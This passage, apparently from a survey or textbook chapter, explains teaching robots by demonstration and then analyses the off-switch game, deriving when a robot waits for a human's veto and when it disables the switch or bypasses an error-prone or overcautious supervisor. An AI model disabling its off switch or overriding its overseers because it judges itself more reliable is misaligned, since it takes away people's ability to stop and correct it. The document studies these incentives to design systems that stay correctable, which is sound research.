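An expert demonstrator considers only the two items she makes herself. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. She might make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, because all three options are then worth 1.

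R knows this rule. If it sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. At that average, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so R makes paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Then 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of one kind are worth only 45, so R makes 50 of each. H can therefore predict the result of each of her options.

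| H makes | Reward now | R's average θ | R then makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 0.25 | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 1 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 2θ | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 90θ | 92θ |

H does best by making one of each when 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. If θ = 0.49, an expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, and R would follow with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If H makes one of each instead, she gets 1 now and 50 later, which is 0.02 less in the first step and 4.1 more in the second.

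This example proves the theorem that, in some games, expert demonstration is not H's best response to a robot that expects it. A single example is enough because the theorem is only that such games exist.

R wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, when it is 0.49. The mistake does no harm, because making 50 of each is also the right choice for 0.49. R would make the same choice if it worked out what H is doing. It would then infer from H's choice of one of each that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the average of that range is still 0.5.

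Near θ = 0.5, H's better choice raises the total from about 46 to 51. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to 69.27, though even a robot that knew θ from the start would reach only 69.28. The example shows that an expert demonstration can be the wrong way to teach, but it would take a different game to show that this matters much.

### A rule for instructive demonstrations

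Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved the paperclip game by checking every option, which is impossible in larger problems. For those they proposed an approximate rule that applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how close the robot is to certain places, with θ as the weights. A path τ then has reward φ(τ)ᵀθ, where the feature counts φ(τ) are the totals it collects of each feature. Two ways of behaving with the same expected feature counts earn the same expected reward, so a robot that expects expert demonstrations can do its job by matching the counts it observed.

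H should therefore show R the feature counts that R would associate with the true θ. The rule picks the path that maximizes

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward H earns along the way. In the second, φ_θ gives the average feature counts that R would expect from someone with her θ, and the squared distance penalizes a path whose feature counts differ from these. η sets how much reward H will give up to make θ clearer to R.

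Suppose place A is worth 1 per step and place B is worth 0.8. An expert walks to A and spends 8 steps there, for a reward of 8. Another path has 5 steps at A and 3 at B, for a reward of 7.4. If R expects someone with H's tastes to spend 4 steps at A and 3 at B on average, the squared mismatch is 25 for the expert's path and 1 for the other. Each path's score is its reward minus η times its mismatch. With η at 0.1, the scores are 5.5 and 7.3, so H visits both places. With η at 0, she stays at A, and R learns little about B.

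The squared distance is used as a substitute for *regret*, the reward R loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ, because computing regret for every possible path would take too long.

### The grid experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a robot that moves around a grid. For the first half of the time, H steers the robot, starting from the middle of the grid, while R observes. R then takes over from a random square. The reward depends on either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a particular point. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random and tried both an expert and an instructive demonstration for each.

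R learned using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes a demonstrator is more likely to take better paths but won't always do so. In one example, the expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so R learned little beyond that square's location. When the demonstration instead followed an instructive path through both areas of high reward, R's estimate of the rewards across the map was much closer to the truth.

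The researchers measured R's regret, how much the rewards it inferred differed from the real ones, and how much the paths produced by those two sets of rewards differed. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. The F statistic, which compares the effect with random variation, was above 962 in every case, so the results are very unlikely to be due to chance, though F does not measure the size of the benefit. The gap was wider with 3 features than with 10 on every measure except regret, which suggests that rewards with fewer features are easier to teach.

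A follow-up experiment varied how competent R expects H to be. R did best with an intermediate assumption that allowed for some error. R learns nothing from H's actions if it expects them to be random. If it expects them to be perfect, many different rewards lead to the same best path, so H can't show which one is hers.

Every "human" in these experiments was a program that followed one of the two rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give up some immediate reward in order to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly. The grid experiment supports the claim that such demonstrations would help, but it isn't evidence that people give them.

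### How people demonstrate

Some evidence came from the same NIPS conference. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who were carrying out a task with people who were teaching it. Their model of a teacher starts from an observer who assumes she is just doing the task. For each possible path, the teacher works out how strongly this observer would come to believe in the true reward, and she favours the paths that make the belief strongest:

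P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α

If one path would leave the observer 80 percent sure of the truth and another 50 percent sure, a teacher picks the clearer path 62 percent of the time when α = 1 and 87 percent of the time when α = 4.

In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other half, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two of the goals could be reached by a route that clearly pointed to them or by routes that could also have led elsewhere. Teachers took the clear route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others, even though arriving at the goal would have shown the partner which one it was. Some teachers also swerved on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

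In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Teachers visited a wider range of safe colours, and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also walked in loops, returning to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' paths, even though it did not account for teaching.

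So people do change their behaviour in order to teach, and the change helps an ordinary algorithm. But the participants believed they were teaching another person, and people might not treat a robot the same way. The participants also gave up nothing by teaching, because extra steps on safe tiles lost no points, and teachers won as many points as everyone else. H in the paperclip game has to give something up, and this experiment did not test whether people will.

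### A robot that expects a lesson

If people teach, a robot could learn faster by taking that into account. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) developed such a robot in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. They replaced the perfectly rational H of the coordinator's solution with a noisily rational one, who judges each action partly by how it will change R's belief. R uses Bayes' rule to interpret her action, given how likely such a person would be to choose it. Because H's choice and R's interpretation depend on each other, Fisac and colleagues solve for a pair that fit together. They call this H *pedagogic* and this R *pragmatic*.

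Their test was a cooking task much like the one Malik and colleagues used a year later. Soup and salad both need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. H wants soup, but R initially thinks she wants salad. On her second turn, H waits. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts as though R already knew the recipe, and it goes on making salad. The pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, so it switches to soup.

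Fisac and colleagues also ran the task with four recipes, starting R with no idea which one H wanted.

| H's noise level | Correct dish, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Correct dish, pedagogic H and pragmatic R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large once H is reasonably accurate. But both players change between the two columns. H ignores what R might infer in the first and plans around it in the second, and R's interpretation changes to match her behavior. H was again simulated, using a model from cognitive science, and always knew what R believed. The table therefore leaves out the case a designer should worry about most, in which the robot wrongly assumes that the person is teaching it.

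### When nobody is teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019) study that case in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. They call H *literal* if she simply pursues her reward and *pedagogic* if she acts to inform a robot that takes her literally. A literal robot assumes a literal human, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic human. The pedagogic robot is the same idea as Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot.

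One of their examples is a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to make the point. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose R starts at 50 percent and sees H on the pavement. A literal robot's belief that grass is allowed falls to

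0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

When H takes the pavement, a pedagogic robot's belief that she doesn't mind the grass falls to zero. If H is literal, doesn't mind the grass and just happens to take the pavement, the robot has ruled out the truth. In the opposite mismatch, a literal robot watching a pedagogic human is only less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where both players receive the same payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff. Then

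U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The second holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, even if she doesn't teach perfectly.

The proof ranks the two mismatches, but the choice of which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. Suppose the four payoffs are 10, 7, 6 and 5. A pedagogic robot then gains 3 with people who teach (10 instead of 7) and loses 1 with people who don't (5 instead of 6), so it is the better choice if more than a quarter of people teach.

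Milli and Dragan therefore used Ho and colleagues' recordings from the tile experiment and had each robot guess which of the eight reward functions was true. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. A less expected result was that the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers, so the problem was its model of people.

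Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model better described only 70 percent of the participants whom Ho and colleagues had asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped by ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90 percent, so the mixture doesn't fully explain the result. The real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways that affected the literal robot less.

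Milli and Dragan tried to fix this with a more accurate model of people, which mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted the teachers' moves far better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. Their small example of how this can happen is adapted here to a kitchen. Coffee drinkers reach for the coffee tin twice and the kettle once. Tea drinkers reach for the kettle twice and the tea tin four times. Model 1 has the correct frequencies for both groups. Model 2 wrongly predicts that tea drinkers choose the kettle two times in three, rather than one in three.

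Model 1 makes the nine observations four times as likely as model 2 does. Yet when R sees someone reach for the kettle, the probability it gives to "tea person" is 1/2 under model 1 and 2/3 under model 2, and 2/3 is the true proportion. Model 2 does better here because its error happens to cancel the error in R's prior, which gave even odds although the data contain twice as many tea people. A designer who improves only the model or only the prior can therefore make the robot worse.

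Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, made robustness to different human strategies a separate requirement.

### Training the teacher

Milli and Dragan suggested keeping the robot simple and helping people teach it. A teacher has an advantage that no learner can match, however clever, because she knows the answer. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied robots that learn from comparisons between two examples. A robot that chooses its own comparison can't know how H will answer, so on average it can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. H can pick a comparison that rules out three quarters. In simulation, a robot with an ideal teacher needed about half as many rounds.

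An ideal teacher also knows exactly what the robot believes, as H does in the models of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Fisac and colleagues. When Mirenzi and Admoni had four teachers take turns without seeing one another's lessons, the teachers wasted rounds on things the robot already knew and lost part of their advantage. Mirenzi and Admoni propose that the robot tell the teacher something it has learned, chosen to correct as many of her false beliefs about the robot as possible. In a study where 101 people each alternated with a simulated second teacher, the robot ended up closer to the true reward when it gave this correction than when it said nothing or gave a plain summary of its beliefs. But in the rounds that the human participants taught, the correction was no better than the summary.

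People can also learn to teach. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had 20 novices show a robot arm how to pick up objects. The study used only demonstrations that succeeded at the task. All 20 novices practised with the same augmented-reality headset, but it showed only half of them a path, a grip and a speed to follow. The researchers then removed this guidance, collected 30 new demonstrations from each person and trained a fresh robot policy on them.

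| Task | Success before practice, guided group | After | Success before practice, unguided group | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a prism | 14% | 75% | 17% | 15% |
| Lift a cube | 22% | 91% | 22% | 25% |

Two months later, with no further training, robots taught by the guided group picked up unfamiliar fruit 85 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the other group.

The unguided group's results count against the 2016 prediction that experienced users will give demonstrations suited to the learner. After 90 practice demonstrations on the prism, these people taught it no better than before. The guided group learned to demonstrate quite differently from Ho and colleagues' participants, who looped and swerved. Sun and colleagues' robot copies movements rather than inferring a reward, and it learned best when the path, grip and timing stayed the same across demonstrations. H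 therefore needs to know how R learns as well as what she wants it to do, because demonstrations that suit one kind of learner may not suit another.

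## The off-switch game: when a robot gains by letting itself be stopped

In the off-switch game, H makes a single yes-or-no decision, whereas in the models of teaching she shows R what she wants over many steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model it as a very small cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another simple model that represents many more complicated situations, and suggest that at the extreme H could represent the human race and R all AI systems together.

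R has one action in mind, such as booking a hotel for H. The action is worth U to her. She knows U, while R has only a belief about it. R moves first and has three options:

- **Act at once**, without giving H a chance to intervene. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this. The result is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is worth 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** H then either lets R go ahead, which is worth U, or switches R off, which is worth 0.

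R wants whatever is best for H, so these values are also R's payoffs. The model assumes that if H lets R go ahead, R does exactly what it proposed. Nalisnick warns in the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem* that this may be hard to enforce.

Even if R knew H's tastes perfectly, it could still need an off switch, because H may know something about the world that R doesn't, for example that the hotel is next to a building site. U is the value of this particular action, so R can be uncertain about U because it lacks facts as well as because it is unsure what H likes.

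The hotel example comes from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through it. The hotel is expensive, and R thinks every value of U from −40 to 60 is equally likely. If R books at once, it expects the average, 10. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, H approves the hotel when U is positive and rejects it when U is negative. R gives a positive U a probability of 60 percent, with an average value of 30 in those cases, so waiting is worth

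0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define R's deference incentive, Δ, as the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative. Let π(U) be the probability that H lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

In the hotel example, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. When E[U] is positive, R's best alternative to waiting is to act, and the two differ only if H presses the switch, so Δ is the harm she prevents minus the good she stops, or E[−U(1 − π(U))]. In this example, she prevents an average loss of 20 with probability 0.4 and stops nothing good, so Δ is 8. When E[U] is negative, R's best alternative is to switch itself off, and Δ is the good she allows minus the harm she allows, or E[π(U)U].

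### Why waiting for a rational human never loses

A *rational* H lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and presses the switch if it is negative. R then receives whichever is larger, U or 0. If the hotel is worth 30, waiting pays 30, acting pays 30 and switching off pays 0. If the hotel is worth −20, waiting pays 0, acting pays −20 and switching off pays 0. Waiting is at least as good as both alternatives for every value of U, so it must be at least as good on average:

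E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of R's best alternative, so Δ can't be negative. This is the first part of the paper's main theorem. The second part is that Δ is strictly positive if R thinks U could be either positive or negative. Waiting then does better than acting whenever U is negative, and better than switching off whenever U is positive, so it does better than both on average.

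If R is sure that the action's value is positive, or sure that it is negative, R has no incentive to wait. For example, if R believes the value is between 10 and 60, acting and waiting both have an expected value of 35.

The theorem applies however confident R is, but the size of Δ depends on that confidence. Neth gives the example of a robot whose belief about the hotel runs from −10 to 90 and who is 90 percent sure that H will like it. Acting is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. This belief covers as wide a range as the first one, but much less of the range is negative. The theorem guarantees that R has some incentive to wait, but that incentive can be so small that a minor delay would outweigh it.

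### When the switch goes off at random

Suppose a loose wire cuts R's power 40 percent of the time, whether the hotel is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and R would do better to bypass the switch and book for an expected 10. A rational H also switches R off 40 percent of the time, yet waiting for her is worth 18. The difference of 12 comes entirely from her pressing the switch only when the hotel is bad.

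If the human's decision to press the off switch doesn't depend on U, waiting is never worth more to the robot than the better of acting and switching itself off. The same limit applied to the robot with one fixed reward.

R bases its choice on its own model of H. If a designer programs R to treat H's presses as random interruptions, R will have no incentive to leave the switch alone, even if H chooses perfectly. It is therefore not enough for R to want what H wants and be unsure what that is. R must also expect H's decision to depend on U.

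### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that H decides correctly with probability p, whatever U is. She lets a good hotel through with probability p and a bad one through with probability 1 − p. Waiting is worth

0.6 × p × 30 + 0.4 × (1 − p) × (−20) = 26p − 8

At p = 0.9, waiting is worth 15.4, and R still waits. If H decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 5. Waiting beats acting when 26p − 8 exceeds 10, which requires p to be above 18/26, or about 0.69. If H is less reliable than that, R bypasses her.

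The two numbers in this threshold come from R's belief. The good hotels add 18 to R's expected value (0.6 × 30) and the bad ones subtract 8 (0.4 × 20). When R expects acting to be better than switching off, it gains by deferring only if p exceeds the amount added divided by the sum of both amounts, here 18/(18 + 8). If R's belief ran from −60 to 40 instead, the threshold would be the same, but R's best alternative to deferring would be to switch itself off, and it would do that if H were too unreliable.

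The more confident robot defers only if H is much more reliable. When its belief runs from −10 to 90, the good part is 40.5 and the bad part 0.5, so the threshold is 40.5/41, or about 0.988. Neth calculates that if H gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, this robot books without asking her. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, R will bypass H if it is confident enough. Neth counts slips, garbled speech, lies and self-deception as wrong answers, which means few real people would meet such a standard.

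This matters more when the stakes are higher. Neth uses another of Russell's examples, a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident about the plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers may carry it out without asking, even though people would want a veto over this kind of decision.

The limiting case is a robot that is certain of U. Suppose it is sure the hotel is worth 10, and H decides correctly 99 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 9.9 and acting 10, so it bypasses her. If R is certain that U equals some number u, then

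Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) when u is positive

Δ = u π(u) when u is negative

In both cases Δ is negative unless H makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this result correctly, but the equation in their preprint swaps the two cases. As printed, it would make Δ zero or more for every H, which contradicts the result it is meant to prove.

One robot is certain the hotel is worth 10, and another believes it is worth somewhere between −40 and 60. Both expect to gain 10 from booking it. The certain robot books without waiting for H if H ever makes mistakes, but the uncertain robot still waits for an H who is wrong three times in ten. This is the paper's best argument for building uncertainty into machines, because real people make mistakes.

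A robot is sometimes right to bypass H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, which is to drive there safely. Even if something were wrong with its driving, the toddler could hardly tell what, and showing a toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The researchers add that the argument concerns limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

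The car uses the same calculation that leads R to book the hotel without asking. That calculation depends only on R's belief about U and its estimate of H's reliability. If R wrongly judges a competent adult to be as unreliable as a toddler, it will bypass her for the same reason.

### Deferring to someone and learning from her

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. In the version I. J. Good published in 1967, a person choosing between several actions can first make a free observation. She expects to do at least as well by looking first, because she can always ignore what she sees and choose as she would have anyway. In the off-switch game, R learns the sign of U from a rational H's decision, and that is all R needs to know to choose between acting and switching off. The Δ of 8 is what decision theorists call the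 expected value of perfect information about the hotel.

Neth shows that the analogy fails once H can be wrong. A robot that waits has to do what H decides, so it can't hear her say no and then book the hotel anyway. Suppose H is right 60 percent of the time and she rejects the hotel. The probability that it is good after all is

0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.5

and booking is still worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. If R could listen first and then decide for itself, it would book whatever she said and expect 10. If it has to obey her, it expects 26 × 0.6 − 8 = 7.6. Her answer does R no harm as information, but the obligation to follow it is worth −2.4.

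For the hotel robot, or any robot that leans towards acting, Δ equals the probability that H presses multiplied by the harm R would expect from the action after seeing her press. A perfectly reliable H presses with probability 0.4, and R then expects a loss of 20 from the action, so Δ is 8. The H who is right 60 percent of the time presses with probability 0.48, but R still expects a gain of 5 from the action, so Δ is −2.4. R therefore gains by keeping its switch exactly when a press would make it expect the action to do harm.

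A robot that bypasses H might still be willing to listen to her and then ignore her, which Neth calls "cold comfort". It is also unclear whether every robot would want to listen. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent that follows one may turn down free information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sophisticated agent should allow that it might update wrongly.

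These two objections are weaker against the off-switch game than against Good's theorem. In the game, H's decision takes effect directly, and R doesn't have to update anything. If R is sure that H is rational, waiting does at least as well as acting or switching off for every value of U, so a cautious robot has the same reason to wait as one that maximizes expected utility. The objections do apply to a robot that hears H's answer and then makes its own choice. The more serious problem is that H may answer wrongly, because that affects both this robot and the one in the game.

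### A formula for normally distributed beliefs

So far H has been equally likely to err about an excellent hotel and a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the noisily rational H, who rarely errs when much is at stake. She chooses between U and 0, so she lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β is her noise level. They also assume that R's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then use a standard property of this distribution. For a smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast,

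E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)]

where f′ is the slope of f. If f is π, the left side is the value of waiting:

E[U π(U)] = μ E[π] + σ² E[π′]

If μ is positive, R's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ gives

Δ = σ² E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π])

and 1 − E[π] is the probability that H presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| E[π]

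where E[π] is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. In both cases the last factor is the probability that H overrules R's own best guess, which the paper calls a *correction*. One formula therefore covers both:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction)

The paper's proof has its two cases swapped in both the preprint and the published version, but the final formula is correct.

The subtracted term is what R would expect to lose if the corrections came at random, as with the loose wire. The other term is what R gains because they aren't random. E[π′] measures how strongly H's approval responds to the action's value, U, and σ² measures how much R has to learn from that response. If H's approval doesn't depend on U, π is flat, so E[π′] is zero and only the loss remains. If H tends to approve worse actions, E[π′] is negative and R never wants to wait for her.

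The table shows the result for an action that R expects to be worth 1, with H's noise level also at 1.

| σ | Benefit, σ²E[π′] | Loss, μ × Pr(correction) | Δ | Δ if H were perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.23 | 0.004 |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | about 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | +0.21 | 0.40 |

At σ = 0.5, R is almost 98 percent sure the action is good, but it expects H to press the switch 28 percent of the time. Most of those presses would be mistakes, so R acts without her. At σ = 2, it expects her to press even more often, but more of those presses would prevent harm. R starts waiting for H once σ reaches about 1.4. The toddler in the car corresponds to a small σ and a large β.

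When μ is 0, the loss term is also 0, and R waits for any noisily rational H, however noisy she is. R is then indifferent between acting and switching itself off, so even a slight tendency in H to choose well makes it worth waiting for her decision.

For the noisily rational H, the average slope is also

E[π′] = E[π(1 − π)] / β

The numerator is largest when R can't predict her choice. If R is nearly sure what she will choose, it gains little by waiting for her decision. The formula divides by β because unpredictable behaviour is useful to R only if it comes from her knowledge of U rather than from noise.

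### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to remove two convenient but often unrealistic assumptions, a bell curve and noisy rationality. They also wanted to treat H as a rational player, as game theory usually does. They add a random move by Nature that sometimes reverses H's utility function, so that she aims for the worse of her two options. With only two options, every mistake means choosing the worse one, so a human who errs 10 percent of the time behaves just like one whose utility function is reversed 10 percent of the time.

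Five numbers then determine what R does:

- P⁺, the probability that the action is good (P⁻ = 1 − P⁺ is the probability that it is bad)
- e⁺, the average value of U if the action is good
- e⁻, the average value of U if the action is bad
- r⁺, the probability that H decides correctly about a good action
- r⁻, the probability that H decides correctly about a bad action

Acting is worth P⁺e⁺ + P⁻e⁻, and waiting is worth

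P⁺ r⁺ e⁺ + P⁻ (1 − r⁻) e⁻

The factor 1 − r⁻ is there because a bad action goes ahead only when H makes a mistake. Wängberg and colleagues have this factor right in the proof of their main theorem, but the theorem itself has r⁻ in its place. The hotel shows which is correct. If H is perfectly rational, the formula above gives 18, while the printed theorem gives 18 − 8 = 10, as though a perfect judge were no help at all. The condition they derive from the theorem for when R should act is also wrong, because no possible values satisfy it. With the correct formula, R prefers to act when

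P⁺ (1 − r⁺) e⁺ > P⁻ r⁻ |e⁻|

The left side is the good that H would stop, and the right side is the harm she would prevent.

Separating the two kinds of error shows that they affect R differently. In the hotel example, H's mistakes have these effects.

| H's behaviour | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 18 | 8 |
| Lets 30% of bad hotels through | 15.6 | 5.6 |
| Rejects 30% of good hotels | 12.6 | 2.6 |
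| Makes both mistakes | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | −10 |

An H who approves too much can never push Δ below zero here, since at worst she lets R do what it would have done without her. Only an H who rejects good proposals gives R a reason to bypass her. A robot inclined to act will therefore defer to a careless supervisor but not to an overcautious one, even though the careless one protects people less.

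Wängberg and colleagues say that their result covers arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of error. The beliefs can indeed be arbitrary, but the errors can't. Multiplying r⁺ by e⁺ is correct only if H is as likely to misjudge a slightly good action as a very good one. Suppose she misjudges every hotel worth between −10 and 10 and no others. Her mistakes reduce the value of waiting by only 1, from 18 to 17. She is right about 5/6 of the good hotels and 3/4 of the bad ones, so the five numbers give

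0.6 × 5/6 × 30 − 0.4 × 1/4 × 20 = 13

This understates Δ by 4. The error is largest for people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, as the noisily rational H does. The original definition of Δ has no such restriction, because it averages π(U)U over every value of U.

### When the robot learns from choices

In all these examples, R starts with a belief and H's only choice is whether to press the off switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add an earlier stage in which H shows R her preferences by choosing between pairs of options. In their example, she compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. R estimates her utility function from these choices, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to the best one she already knows, or leave the decision to her. They criticize Wängberg and colleagues for leaving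 out this learning, and find it counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimizes her utility.

Their results match those of the 2016 game. An uncertain robot always does best to defer to a rational person. If the person makes random errors, the robot defers only if it is uncertain, and even then its choice depends on how large the errors and the uncertainty are.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, H had a randomly drawn utility function and made 30 noisy comparisons. R then estimated her utility in four ways. One method kept only the most likely utility function, which is similar to what an ordinary neural network would produce, and robots that used it never deferred. The other three also estimated the uncertainty of the result, and robots that used them sometimes deferred. The differences between these three were fairly small, so even a rough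 estimate of uncertainty was much better than none.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. The simulations support this for a robot that decides by comparing expected utilities, although for such a robot the result follows from the algebra. The implications for a language model are less clear. Neth points out that nothing in the design of such systems obviously corresponds to a rule for maximizing expected utility. A network that has learned to ask for permission could do so without calculating Δ.

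In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers point out that H may seem to make errors when she is actually unable to rank two options, for instance a hotel with a view and a hotel near her meeting. If R makes her choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. R will conclude that she is unreliable, which weakens its reason to defer to her. They therefore propose letting H answer that she can't compare the two. People who rate pairs of answers for training language models often don't have that option.

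The same paper proposes a way to make R obedient without relying on Δ. R would rank its options first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and only then by how well they serve the task, so no task benefit could justify ignoring the instruction. This removes the risk that R will override a competent person because it is overconfident. But the car would also have to obey its toddler passenger if the toddler could give the instruction.

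### How much uncertainty a designer should want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why it is a bad idea to make R as uncertain as possible, even if uncertainty makes R defer. They imagine a designer who programs R for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how U varies between customers, and expects each customer to give R a rough indication of what the action is worth to them. She can make R more uncertain than it should be by programming it to treat this indication as less reliable than it is.

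In the hotel example, suppose the customer decides correctly 90 percent of the time, and an early remark reveals that he will like the hotel. U then lies between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. If R believes him, it books at once and earns 30 on average. If R ignores the remark, it still believes that U lies between −40 and 60. Δ is then 15.4 − 10 = 5.4, so R proposes the hotel and waits. The customer rejects it by mistake one time in ten, so R earns only 27 on average. By making R ignore the remark, the designer strengthens its incentive to defer but leaves the customer worse off.

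The opposite mistake also lowers R's payoff. If the remark meant nothing and R took it as proof, R would book at once and earn an average of 10, instead of the 15.4 it could have earned by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Their simulations show the same pattern. They drew customers' values from a bell curve, added noise to each customer's indication, and varied how uncertain R was after hearing it. R earned the most when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty than that still raised Δ but lowered R's earnings. They take this as evidence that systems that let people turn them off are likely to be less valuable. The simulations support a narrower claim, since the loss comes from uncertainty beyond what the facts justify. A robot with the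 right amount of uncertainty loses nothing by deferring whenever Δ is positive.

The loss is greater when R has more actions to choose from. Suppose one of ten hotels is worth 30 to H, the others are worth −20, and R can propose only one. If R uses her hints to identify the good hotel, it earns 30. If it is too uncertain to use them, it has to pick at random. A perfectly rational H rejects a bad hotel, so R does no harm, but her veto doesn't lead R to a better proposal, and it earns only 0.1 × 30 = 3 on average. With two hotels, it would have earned 15. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that value fell more sharply as the number of possible actions rose. They expect incentives for human oversight to be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

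Too much uncertainty also uses up H's time. Nalisnick notes that if R's belief always leaves some chance of harm, R will ask about everything, and nothing will be automated. In the basic game, these demands on H's time don't affect R's score, because there is no penalty for using her attention and she has only one proposal to consider.

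## Obedience over many orders

In the off-switch game, R starts with a belief about what H wants and decides once whether to defer to her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and has to learn θ from them. This robot also has more freedom than R, because it hears each order before it acts and can then do something else.

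### The supervision model

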